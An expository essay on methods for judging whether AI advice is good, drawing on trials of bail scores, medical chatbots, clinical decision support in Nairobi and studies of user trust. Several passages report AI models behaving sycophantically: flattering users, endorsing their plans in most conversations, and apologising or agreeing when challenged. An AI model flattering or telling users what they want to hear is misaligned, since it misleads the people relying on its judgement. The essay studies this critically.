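Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Klein studied firefighters and others who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they largely agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that signs available beforehand predict what will happen, and the professional must have had enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Both conditions hold for nurses who can sense that a newborn has an infection before a blood test shows it. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges.

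An AI system can learn from other people's records, so it doesn't need feedback on its own advice. But anyone checking whether its advice is good, like anyone learning from feedback, needs results that come soon, depend little on luck and can be compared.

| Advice | Regular environment? | Feedback | Can a record build up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to fix a program that won't run | Yes | Minutes | Yes, even for one user |
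| Which visa form to send | Yes | Weeks | Yes |
| Whether a share will rise this week | Hardly | A week | Yes, but it will mostly show luck |
| Whether to take a drug that prevents heart attacks | Yes, across large groups | Years | Only in studies of thousands of patients |
| Which pension fund to join | Fees are predictable, returns much less so | Decades | Only for parts of the choice, such as fees |
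| Whether to move to Melbourne | Weakly | Years, and unclear even then | Hardly |

An irregular environment limits how good any adviser can be, but some can still be better than others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of the rules' advantage came from applying weak clues the same way every time. An AI system might therefore be a better judge than the nurse even in the last row of the table, though its record wouldn't show whether it was. A language model would lose some of that advantage if its answers varied from run to run.

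### Choosing at random who gets the advice

A researcher can supply the missing comparison by choosing at random who gets the advice. The two groups will be alike on average, so any difference between their results comes from the advice or from chance, and a large enough trial makes chance an unlikely explanation. The researcher still has to wait for results that come late, such as those of pension advice.

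It does help with selective labels. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge either released people on a promise to return or demanded cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk-scoring formula. The following invented figures show how the comparison works, with 1,000 cases in each group:

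| | Released on a promise | Later broke the terms | Behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Judge with the score | 720 | 150 | 570 |

Nobody knows how many of the people who faced cash bail would have behaved without it. But because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would behave if released, so ten more well-behaved releases mean ten fewer needless demands for bail. With the score, the judge made ten fewer mistakes of that kind but released ten more people who broke the terms. If both mistakes are equally bad, the score made no difference overall. In the real cases, too, it made no significant difference to the judge's error rate.

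The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge has seen it. A chatbot that advises people directly can't meet this condition, because a nurse who is told she will love Melbourne may try harder to love it. Researchers would instead have to follow up everyone in the trial, including the nurses who stayed at home, and compare how the trial's two groups fared.

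### Replaying old decisions

A quicker test is to give an AI system old cases, with only the information available at the time, and compare its choices with what happened. D'Amour points out that this is impossible with people, because a loan officer who has decided a case with AI help cannot go back and decide it without that help.

The Dane County cases show the limits of replaying. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the score, and the score disagreed with the judge's decision in 284 of them. In 195 of these the score was harsher, and since the judge had released the person, the records show which was right. In the other 89 the judge demanded bail and the score would not have, so the records don't show how the person would have behaved if released without it. If all 89 people would have behaved, the judge was wrong every time, and if none would have, the score was wrong every time.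 Those 89 cases are 9.4% of the total, so on this evidence alone the gap between the two error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by using both halves of the trial. They found that the score alone would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model from 2024.

Filling in the missing answers from people with similar files whom the judge released assumes that the files contain everything relevant the judge knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that judges may see things that nobody records, in which case the people they release differ from the people they don't, even when the files match.

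Advice about pension funds is easier to check in one respect, because a fund's return hardly depends on whether one saver joined it. A tester can look up how every fund available in 1990 performed, including those the saver rejected. But today's models were trained on text about what happened after 1990, so their advice may benefit from hindsight. Savers who retired at the same time also had the same market luck, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand independent cases.

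### Early results in place of final ones

A proxy outcome is an early or easily measured result that researchers use in place of the one that matters. For the pension, they might check how much the saver has paid in after a year.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind one common method of predicting final results from early ones. Besides random assignment, or something equivalent, the method relies on two main assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the early results capture every way the advice affects the final result. This fails if the chatbot persuades the saver to pay in more but also steers him into an expensive fund. The second, comparability, is that the link between early and final results in older records still holds for the new cases. A change in tax law could break that link.

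Older records can also mislead when a third factor affects both the proxy and the final result. Richer people pay in more during the first year and retire with more for other reasons, so the records make an extra payment look more helpful than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this kind of error can lead researchers to approve a change that improves the proxy but worsens the final result, which is called the surrogate paradox.

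Online companies have the most experience with proxies, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about long-term use. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts thought changes rarely help at first and harm later, or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of its content. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait for a random group of users, those users were more active than others after a month and less active after two years.

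An AI adviser is more like the Facebook case than a typical Netflix test, because a system that flatters people could please them this week but serve them badly for years. Two months is also very short compared with the decades a pension covers. The final result that platforms care about is usually continued use or revenue, which can rise even if the user's life doesn't improve. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

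### Asking experts to rate the advice

Experts can judge advice without waiting for its results. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they compared the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources, and did not know where each reply came from. Kumar and colleagues call these raters experts but concede that the term may not technically apply.

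GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ranked above the Reddit comments, and their lead grew when raters considered which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o, the older model, scored slightly better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Raters often recognised that the models' replies were written by AI and preferred them anyway.

These ratings measure how good advice looks to an informed stranger. They are somewhat useful, since a stranger can notice that a reply is vague or rude, or that it ignores half the question. But the raters knew only what the poster had written, and their answers about long-term benefit are forecasts, because nobody checked whether the poster followed any advice or became more disciplined.

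Presentation may also have influenced the raters. In a follow-up with 49 raters, an AI edited the top Reddit comments, lengthening them from an average of 113 words to 317, and these versions ranked first overall. When the AI instead used the earlier raters' suggestions, the comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may have contained better advice as well as more of it. The ranking also depended on the question, with edited GPT-4o replies ranking first when the researchers asked about long-term benefit.

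Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to raters too. A specialist who reviews treatment plans has usually seen the outcomes of many similar patients. A teacher who advises people on self-discipline seldom learns whether her advice worked, so her rating of someone else's advice is much weaker evidence.

### Choices with a plainly worse option

Advice about some choices can be checked without waiting for a result or asking an expert. Suppose two pension funds hold exactly the same shares and differ only in their annual fees, 0.1% and 1%. The expensive fund is worse whatever the markets do. If the shares return 5% a year before fees, it will leave a saver with about 23% less after 30 years than the cheaper one would. A tester can write hundreds of cases like this, bury the fees in realistic detail, and count how often the system recommends the worse fund.

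The test assumes that the options are alike in every other respect that matters to the saver. It is better at exposing bad advisers than at identifying good ones. A system that often picks the expensive fund shouldn't advise anyone about pensions, but one that never does may still be poor at judging how much risk a particular saver can bear.

### When people disagree about what counts as a good result

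Every method except the last requires someone to decide which results are good, and how good they are. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that courts use predictions of reoffending in bail decisions. Even a perfect prediction would not settle how much risk justifies restricting someone's freedom. People can also disagree about the measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, but arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

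Researchers can at least show how much the conclusion depends on the values. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how bad a needless demand for bail counted as, compared with releasing someone who then breaks the terms. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge over the score if the needless demand was at least 1.63 times as bad. For new violent crime, it favoured the judge if the ratio was at least 0.35. Below those ratios the evidence favoured neither, and it did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. People with quite different values could therefore agree that there was no case for replacing the judge with the score, though not on whether the judge was better.

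The nurse could do the same with her own choice. She might ask the system for separate forecasts of her income, her friendships and how often she would see her father, then check whether one city is better under every weighting she finds reasonable. If it is, she needs to trust only the forecasts. If the answer changes with the weights, no record of other nurses' results can show that the system weighs them better than she does. Asking her in two years whether she is glad she went wouldn't show this either, because by then she may care less about what she gave up.

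## Randomised trials: what happens to people who follow AI advice

A randomised trial comes closest to testing Raz's condition, because the people who don't get the AI's advice show roughly how the others would have fared on their own.

Researchers can't make people in a trial follow the AI's advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that people choose well 50% of the time on their own and would choose well 70% of the time if they always followed the AI. If a random quarter of the people who have the AI follow it and the rest ignore it, the group will choose well 55% of the time. The trial will show a gain of 5 percentage points, although the people who followed the AI gained 20.

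Such a trial measures advised accuracy, which is how often people are right when they decide with the AI's advice. A health service deciding whether to give everyone a chatbot needs this figure. But it may underestimate how often someone would be right if they did whatever the system recommended. The result also depends on what the comparison group had, such as a search engine, a clinician's usual care or another conversation with a chatbot.

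### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the kind of advice the nurse wants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative UK sample of 2,302 people talked for 20 minutes to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

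Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The rate was somewhat lower for careers than for health, but it stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. The researchers defined stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the recommended action was. If people should check more when more is at stake, as Raz holds, the high-stakes rate is a little worrying, though people can follow advice after checking it carefully.

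The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

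These results don't show that the advice was useless. Both groups talked to an AI, and 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following its advice, so the trial had no comparison group of people who relied on their own judgement. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of whether many decisions were good. A man whom the chatbot persuades to see a doctor about a lump may have made an excellent choice and feel no happier.

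The 75.6% is also hard to interpret because it is self-reported and includes people who would have done the same thing anyway. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

### Where users of medical chatbots lost the right answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did include people who were not assigned an AI. Between August and October 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden, severe headache, and asked them to imagine having the problem at home. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an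 ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than these users, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the AI users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

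The transcripts show that the right answer got lost in two places:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss, of about 26 percentage points on average, occurred largely because users left out relevant details. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion,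 but the correct answer was gallstones.

The models were also sensitive to wording. Two participants described the same headache, stiff neck and dislike of light. One wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. The other mentioned neither fact and was told to rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue to a doctor, but a patient may not know to mention it.

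The second loss was larger, at roughly 34 points or more. Even when a relevant condition had come up, at most about half of the users named it afterwards. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random, which is another example of the novice–expert problem.

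Naming the condition matters less than knowing what to do about it. A person who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage has chosen well even if she thinks it is meningitis. The models were much weaker at choosing what to do than at naming conditions, and were right in 56.3% of cases when they worked alone. People who used them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the controls. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That fits the results for naming conditions, but it is too strong for the choice of what to do.

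Participants read about the symptoms rather than having them. A real patient knows her own body better, but she may also be frightened or in pain. It's hard to say which way these differences would change the results.

Developers would find it much cheaper to test a chatbot on simulated patients than on real people, as Microsoft did with its diagnostic system. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose. Exam scores were little better at predicting how real users would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

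### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

People with medical training should be better at using medical advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this twice with its clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read each patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

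*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits that took place between January and April 2025. Penda had given the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

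These gains depended on persuading clinicians to act on the alerts. The tool also ran for the other half of the clinicians but hid its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones it would have shown. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those who didn't, and they made only 4% fewer treatment errors. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

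OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. A more basic limitation is that the raters saw only records, so the care may look better than it was if the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

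### Better plans, but no clear benefit to patients

The second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured how patients fared. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which by then used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the treatment plans as more appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

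The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failures included patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or turned out to have had a condition that the clinician missed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

These raw percentages, which make the tool look slightly harmful, don't account for the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The evidence therefore favours the tool but doesn't rule out that it made no difference.

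A larger trial might have settled the matter. Agweyu and colleagues had planned theirs to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect of a tool that only comments on a clinician's notes. If the failure rate is p without the tool and q with it, the number of patients needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from the same two conventional choices as in Kotawala's formula for comparing two judges. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005², or about 10,800 patients per group. In practice it needs more, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues increased the number by half to allow for this.

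| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | After allowing for shared clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The researchers analysed about 4,700 patients per group. If the tool had prevented a quarter of all failures, a trial of that size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, with 14 patients affected in the AI group and 17 in the other. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial therefore can't rule out rare, serious harms from the tool, although the researchers attributed none to it.

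Better plans may have produced so little measurable benefit because many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points this out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The earlier Penda study makes this explanation plausible. If more than half of visits contained a treatment error and treatment fails for only about 2% of patients, most errors do no visible harm within two weeks.

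Clinicians also ignored much sound advice. The reviewing physicians rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in 57%. The reviewers thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. As in the invented example, the trial's results may therefore understate the effect of following the tool's advice.

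This is fairly good evidence for a clinic deciding whether to offer such a tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. But the trial doesn't show what would happen to patients if a clinic required its staff to follow the alerts, because no one in the trial had to follow them.

### When the average hides two opposite effects

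A trial's average result doesn't show for whom Raz's condition holds. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with hundreds of small business owners in Kenya. Some received a business adviser based on GPT-4, while the control group got a standard business guide. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit.

Within that average, owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling lost nearly 10%. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and that the difference seems to come from which suggestions they chose to carry out. Subgroup results are less secure than a trial's main result, and the gain among the stronger owners is uncertain. But the explanation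 fits Bean and colleagues' study, whose participants also had several suggestions to choose from and chose poorly.

The owners who most needed a better judge were the least able to tell good advice from bad. This is evidence against the idea that people can make up for an adviser's weaknesses with their own judgement. For these owners, a system that gave one well-tested recommendation might be safer than one that gave ten ideas of mixed quality.

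A small trial of diet advice found no clear effect in either direction. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, started with a rule-based chatbot that commented on people's food diaries. For some users, they added a language model, Llama 3 8B, that reworded the chatbot's messages. For others, the model also offered counselling about problems such as eating under stress. In an earlier test, people had preferred about 65% of the reworded messages to the originals.

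The trial ran for seven weeks in 2024, and 81 people completed it. The additions did not consistently improve diet, mood or use of the chatbot. One of 18 comparisons of how well the groups kept to their nutritional goals was statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. However, with 26 to 28 people per group, the researchers could have detected only large effects. All three groups had a chatbot, so the trial did not test whether having a diet chatbot is better than having none.

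### Whether these results apply to newer models

Every AI in these trials is now old. According to The Star, OpenAI said that the version of ChatGPT Bean and colleagues tested had been withdrawn, and that current models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The 34.5% figure may therefore no longer hold.

But more medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap in naming conditions, because the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts. It could have helped more with deciding what to do, which the models got right only 56.3% of the time. Bean told the newspaper that users shouldn't have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should gather information as doctors do.

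*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a vague worry and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a patient's history. In a classic study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

There is good evidence that an AI can do some of this work. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis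 the participant had received from a clinician, so they could check accuracy only for the minority who reported one.

Better questions address the first of the two losses in Bean and colleagues' trial. The second loss was larger and came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation. Breda and colleagues did not test for it, because they measured the AI's list of diagnoses, not what people did with the list. A list of five diagnoses could even make the second loss worse.

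OpenAI has also objected to a test of its ChatGPT Health service, saying the test didn't reflect normal use because the service is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). That may be a fair criticism of some tests, but Bean and colleagues' participants could send as many messages as they liked. The same article quotes the physician John Mafi, who wants controlled trials before companies release chatbots that make decisions affecting people's lives.

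Another possible remedy is to give the model more information about its user. In the UK trial, giving GPT-4o people's personal details and survey answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At follow-up, people who had talked to this version had slightly better well-being than those who had talked to the version without the information, but no better than the hobby group.

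Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation over a longer period. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their answers to a long survey, or one that had neither. Repeated use did much more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close to them people found the AI. The trial had no group without an AI, and it measured attitudes and behaviour towards the chatbot, so it provides no evidence about whether anyone's relationships improved.

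### A trial with a 2026 model

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how much of it to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The trial had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

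People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that advice changes what people do. The AI explicitly or implicitly endorsed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and someone who hears her own plan endorsed has little reason to change it. She might also truthfully report that she followed the advice, as three-quarters of the people in the UK trial reported.

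There is no correct amount to give to charity, so this trial can't show whether the AI was a better judge than its users. It does show that a model's answer in a test can differ greatly from the advice it gives in conversation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

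## Experiments and surveys: how well people judge an AI's reliability

The nurse has used her chatbot for a year and now thinks it judges most things better than she does. Most users have only an impression like this to go on. Her impression is evidence only if she would have formed a different one of a worse system. If she would have been just as pleased with a chatbot that was wrong twice as often, she can't tell from her satisfaction which of the two she has.

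Researchers can test how well people judge an AI's reliability by controlling how often the AI is right, or what it displays with its answers, and measuring whether people's opinion of it changes to match.

### What people infer from mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules gave them no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth, so someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time, and didn't mind risk, should have bid 45 cents.

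| Failures seen in ten attempts | Bid if that rate continued | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People thought less of the tool when it failed more, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, while bids based only on its record would have fallen by 20. The small drop could be reasonable, since participants had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, and ten attempts are too few to overturn a firm opinion about AI. Still, they seem to have undervalued the best version of the tool much more than the worst.

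The kind of mistakes people see might matter as well as the number. If a migration lawyer gets the simplest visa rule wrong, a client can reasonably expect worse on the hard ones, but that inference is unsafe with AI because its competence is so uneven. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made the inference about AI anyway. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people judged a predictive model to be less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy, and Raux and Dreyfuss found much the same. Older research on "algorithm aversion" found that people abandon a simple algorithm after small mistakes they would forgive in a human adviser.

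Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result, so they showed some participants failures on the simplest diagrams and others failures on the most complex. The two groups' average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. On a questionnaire, however, people's expectations of AI fell more after failures on the simplest diagrams. Average bids also can't show whether anyone learned to bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

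### Explanations that persuade

Most chatbots give reasons with their answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasons help people who can't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged an answer right or wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different beside the answer. The figures for wrong answers below are derived from the published rates.

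| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. This fits the results for one-sided explanations fairly well, but it is too negative about the full reasoning, which led to as many correct judgements as the arguments for and against. Those arguments helped people reject wrong answers, while the full reasoning mostly helped them accept right ones. The groups were small, so many of these differences could be due to chance. No group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

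The same people would lose more by being too suspicious of a better AI, though gullibility looks like the main danger when the AI is wrong half the time. If the nurse's system were right 85% of the time, and she accepted and rejected its answers at the rates in the last row, she would reject about 275 right answers and 80 wrong ones out of 1,000. More than three-quarters of her rejections would be mistakes, so she would do better to accept everything. She would probably accept more answers from a system she knew to be good, but that wouldn't make her any better at spotting the wrong ones.

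The nurse's position is closer to that of participants in an experiment who knew something the AI didn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire, with recommendations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first half, participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half, they also saw a personality rating, which they knew the AI hadn't seen. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be the better judge in the first half and the participants in the second.

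Showing people the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with it from 88.7% to about 90% in the first half, when they were right to rely on it. In the second half, when they should have relied on it less, showing the reasoning raised agreement more, from 77.3% to about 81.5%. The personality rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points if they saw no reasoning, 16.2 if they saw a short version and 15.0 if they saw a long one. The improvement may have been smaller with reasoning partly because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half. But the pattern of agreement suggests that the nurse could rely on the AI too much if its very sensible page about Melbourne leaves out her father's forgetfulness, which she knows about.

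In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on theory and earlier research, with no new experiment. They argue that text in which a model seems to consider a view and then correct itself resembles a person thinking, so readers come to see the system as able to exercise judgement. They don't claim that this is enough to make people defer, since we wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose even though they can think. People must also believe that the system knows more than they do.

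Lack and colleagues would discourage users from asking a model for its reasons at all. This advice goes further than the experiments support. The reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but arguments on both sides seem to help a little, and reasons that cite a rule give the nurse something to look up.

### Agreement and flattery

People also trust an AI more when it agrees with them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people model reasoning that contained mistakes, and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Those who agreed more also noticed fewer of the mistakes. This is a problem for deciding when to defer, because the nurse can learn that the AI is the better judge only from questions on which they disagree, and those disagreements make her trust it less.

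*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traces models' sycophancy partly to a similar bias in the human ratings that developers train them on. Sycophancy may also help explain why people in the charity trial trusted ChatGPT-5.5 more than human advisers, who endorsed their plans far less often.

A user who objects to an answer to test how solid it is can learn more from whether the claim changes than from the tone of the reply. Alnasser and colleagues used simulated users to object to answers from 14 models, for example by calling an answer baseless, and collected 32,340 replies. The models validated the user, by apologising, praising or agreeing, in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim unchanged in 65%. They apologised in a third of replies, and most of those replies repeated the same claim.

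She may learn little even from that. The share of replies in which a model abandoned its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. If 15% of GPT-5.2's answers were wrong, and every claim it abandoned was one of these, 14.3% of the answers it kept or only softened would still be wrong. A model that abandons its claim 40% of the time will probably abandon many right answers too. The study didn't score whether the original claims were right, so it can't show which models had good reason to abandon them.

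Replies also varied with the subject. When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies, compared with 6% for questions of fact. A user could mistake such a referral for uncertainty about the particular answer, when it is closer to a habitual response to health questions.

### Whether people notice that AI has helped them

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined whether software developers who had worked both with and without AI could tell which went better. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task.

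| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take two hours without AI, the developers believed that AI had saved them 24 minutes, but it had added about 23. They were experienced and were judging their own work, yet doing the work hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both ways, so each developer had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The nurse can't make this kind of comparison between Melbourne and Manchester either.

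The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the developers keenest on using AI didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

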